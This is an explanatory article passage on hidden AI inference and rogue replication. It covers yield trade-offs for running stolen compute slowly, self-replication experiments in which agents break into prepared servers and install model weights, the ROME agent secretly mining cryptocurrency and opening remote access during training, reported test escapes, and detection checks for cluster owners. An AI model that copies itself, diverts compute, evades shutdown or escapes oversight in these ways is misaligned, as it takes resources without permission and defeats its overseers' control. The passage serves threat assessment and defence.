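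The value of a machine's work also affects how fast the thief should run it. In the fixed-size botnet from the section on yield, each lost machine costs *c* to replace. With the same discovery rates, running at full speed earns more than running at one-third speed unless *c* exceeds the value of about 17 days of full-speed output, which is roughly $400 to $800 for an A100. Hijacked PCs cost a cent or less, so their operators had little reason to be careful. A server with a suitable accelerator is much harder to find and might well take hundreds of dollars' worth of effort to replace. That makes hidden inference harder to start, but it also gives a thief who has such a server a reason to run it slowly.

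### Would AI agents spread to other people's machines?

Much of the debate concerns AI agents rather than human thieves. In 2024, METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described a threat it called "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources, copy themselves and evade shutdown.

In online debates about this kind of agent, critics argue that agents become easier to detect the more work they do, and that stopping them from paying for computing would be fairly simple. People who take the threat more seriously concede that such agents could be kept off most GPUs, but argue that shutting down all of them would be hard. These positions are compatible, because a small population of slow agents could survive even if a large one would be easy to prevent, though the slow agents would get little done.

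An AI agent whose main goal is to keep existing might accept running slowly. In the yield model, staying on a machine would then have value in itself, like a botnet's income from other sources, and the best load would fall, possibly to a few percent. Whether any AI system has such a goal is a separate question. Air and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, although the success rate of models told to try rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

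Other researchers have looked for replication that nobody requested. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test in which agents managed a busy service on a cluster of machines, under instructions that did not mention replication. The 2026 edition adds a test in which an automatic process keeps shutting down the agents' services to free up resources. This resembles running on a machine whose owner regularly cleans up, but the test concerns copying, not running slowly.

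Experiments on AI self-replication have advanced quickly. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) found that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves, but the agent already had access to the machine that would receive the copy.

Air and colleagues made the agent break into the server first, by finding a flaw in a web application and obtaining login details. It then had to copy the model's weights and software to the server and start the model there. They counted an attempt as successful if the copy answered requests, and excluded attempts in which the model refused.

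| Model | Released | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, which their developers keep private, so they installed the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. When that model had to copy itself, it succeeded in 9 of 47 attempts. In a separate trial, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and spread in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first prompt.

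The researchers had prepared the targets for the test. Each had a suitable GPU and a flaw that was easy to exploit, none had the defences of a real company's server, and the agents knew the address to attack. Air and colleagues think finding machines with suitable GPUs on the internet is probably the main obstacle to replication in the real world, because few servers reachable from outside have them. They expect such servers to become more common as models shrink and more organisations install GPUs.

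The experiments show that current agents can install a model on a machine they have broken into. The results don't provide an estimate of *a* or *b*, because nobody was trying to find the copies and none of them had to last.

Anthropic and OpenAI have given replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first listed it among the abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, but no longer does. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't affect whether the company releases a model.

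A model too large for ordinary servers would have to run where suitable accelerators are already installed, and AI companies have the most of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk of rogue deployments inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### Incidents that resemble hidden inference

Air and colleagues provided all the machines in their experiments, so no model ran on stolen accelerators. Several events outside such experiments resemble hidden inference but differ in what ran or where it ran.

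One involved ROME, an AI agent that a team at Alibaba trained to do programming tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's report, describes how the company's firewall raised alerts about traffic from the training servers, some of which looked like cryptomining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. But the alerts continued, so they compared the alert times with the training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes when the agent was running code. The agent had used some of the GPUs assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency, and had opened a connection to an outside machine that allowed remote access. Nobody had asked it to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks.

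In this case, an AI agent diverted accelerators to mining, but the model itself ran where its developers intended. The case is still relevant to hidden inference because it shows that an agent can misuse accelerators without being told to, and that network monitoring can reveal the misuse when the training results don't.

Some malware sends requests to a language model, for example to have it write commands. If the model runs on a commercial provider's servers, the infected computer doesn't need an accelerator or a copy of the weights. Even if the malware is well hidden, the inference runs on hardware whose owner knows that it is running a model.

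In July and August 2026, AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents had escaped from tests. Anthropic said its models had escaped a test and hacked three organizations (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*; Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies*). OpenAI had announced similar incidents a week earlier (ABC News, 2026). Further disclosures on 5 August described one agent that faked identities to plant malware and another that broke into a real website (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*).

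An agent can do all this while its model keeps running on its developer's accelerators. The disclosures are evidence that agents can get into machines without permission, but running a model on those machines would also require copying the weights and finding enough memory to hold them.

### What can owners check?

A cluster owner's most useful check is to compare the memory in use on each GPU with the list of jobs that should be running there. A GPU with no known job should have almost empty memory, so several gigabytes in use would be a reason to investigate, even if the GPU is idle.

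Idle programs are common, so a loaded but inactive GPU is weak evidence of theft by itself. Lei and colleagues found that 15% of long jobs spent more than half their running time doing almost nothing. In the university cluster, 0.6% of all jobs held a GPU for more than eight hours without using it at all. But those jobs were linked to named users, so an administrator could ask them what the jobs were for.

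The comparison doesn't need elaborate equipment. Lei and colleagues matched each second of GPU activity to a job using software that took up less than 0.05% of the processor's time. NVIDIA describes a similar system, built on its own monitoring software, that traces idle GPU time to particular jobs. Such systems run day and night, so their records cover the hours when nobody is at work.

Owners can look for other signs as well:

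- **Power.** An empty GPU that draws 110 watts instead of 35 probably has a program loaded. An outside power meter is a useful second source, since malware such as SANSAR can falsify the machine's own readings.
- **Large transfers.** The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B take up about 119 GB, far more than a mining program, and they have to reach the machine somehow.
- **New model servers.** Air and colleagues list unfamiliar programs for running language models among the signs of a self-replicating agent, along with unusual GPU use and scanning of the network.

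Companies that work with AI move large models and start new model servers every day, so these signs are more informative on a machine that isn't expected to run a model. For example, a 119 GB download would be unusual on a hospital's image-processing server.

A job list can miss misuse within a listed job, as the ROME incident illustrates. The agent mined cryptocurrency on GPUs that the cluster had assigned to its training, so their memory and power use would have matched a known job. The team found the mining because the firewall logged traffic separately, and they could compare those logs with what the agent was doing at the time.
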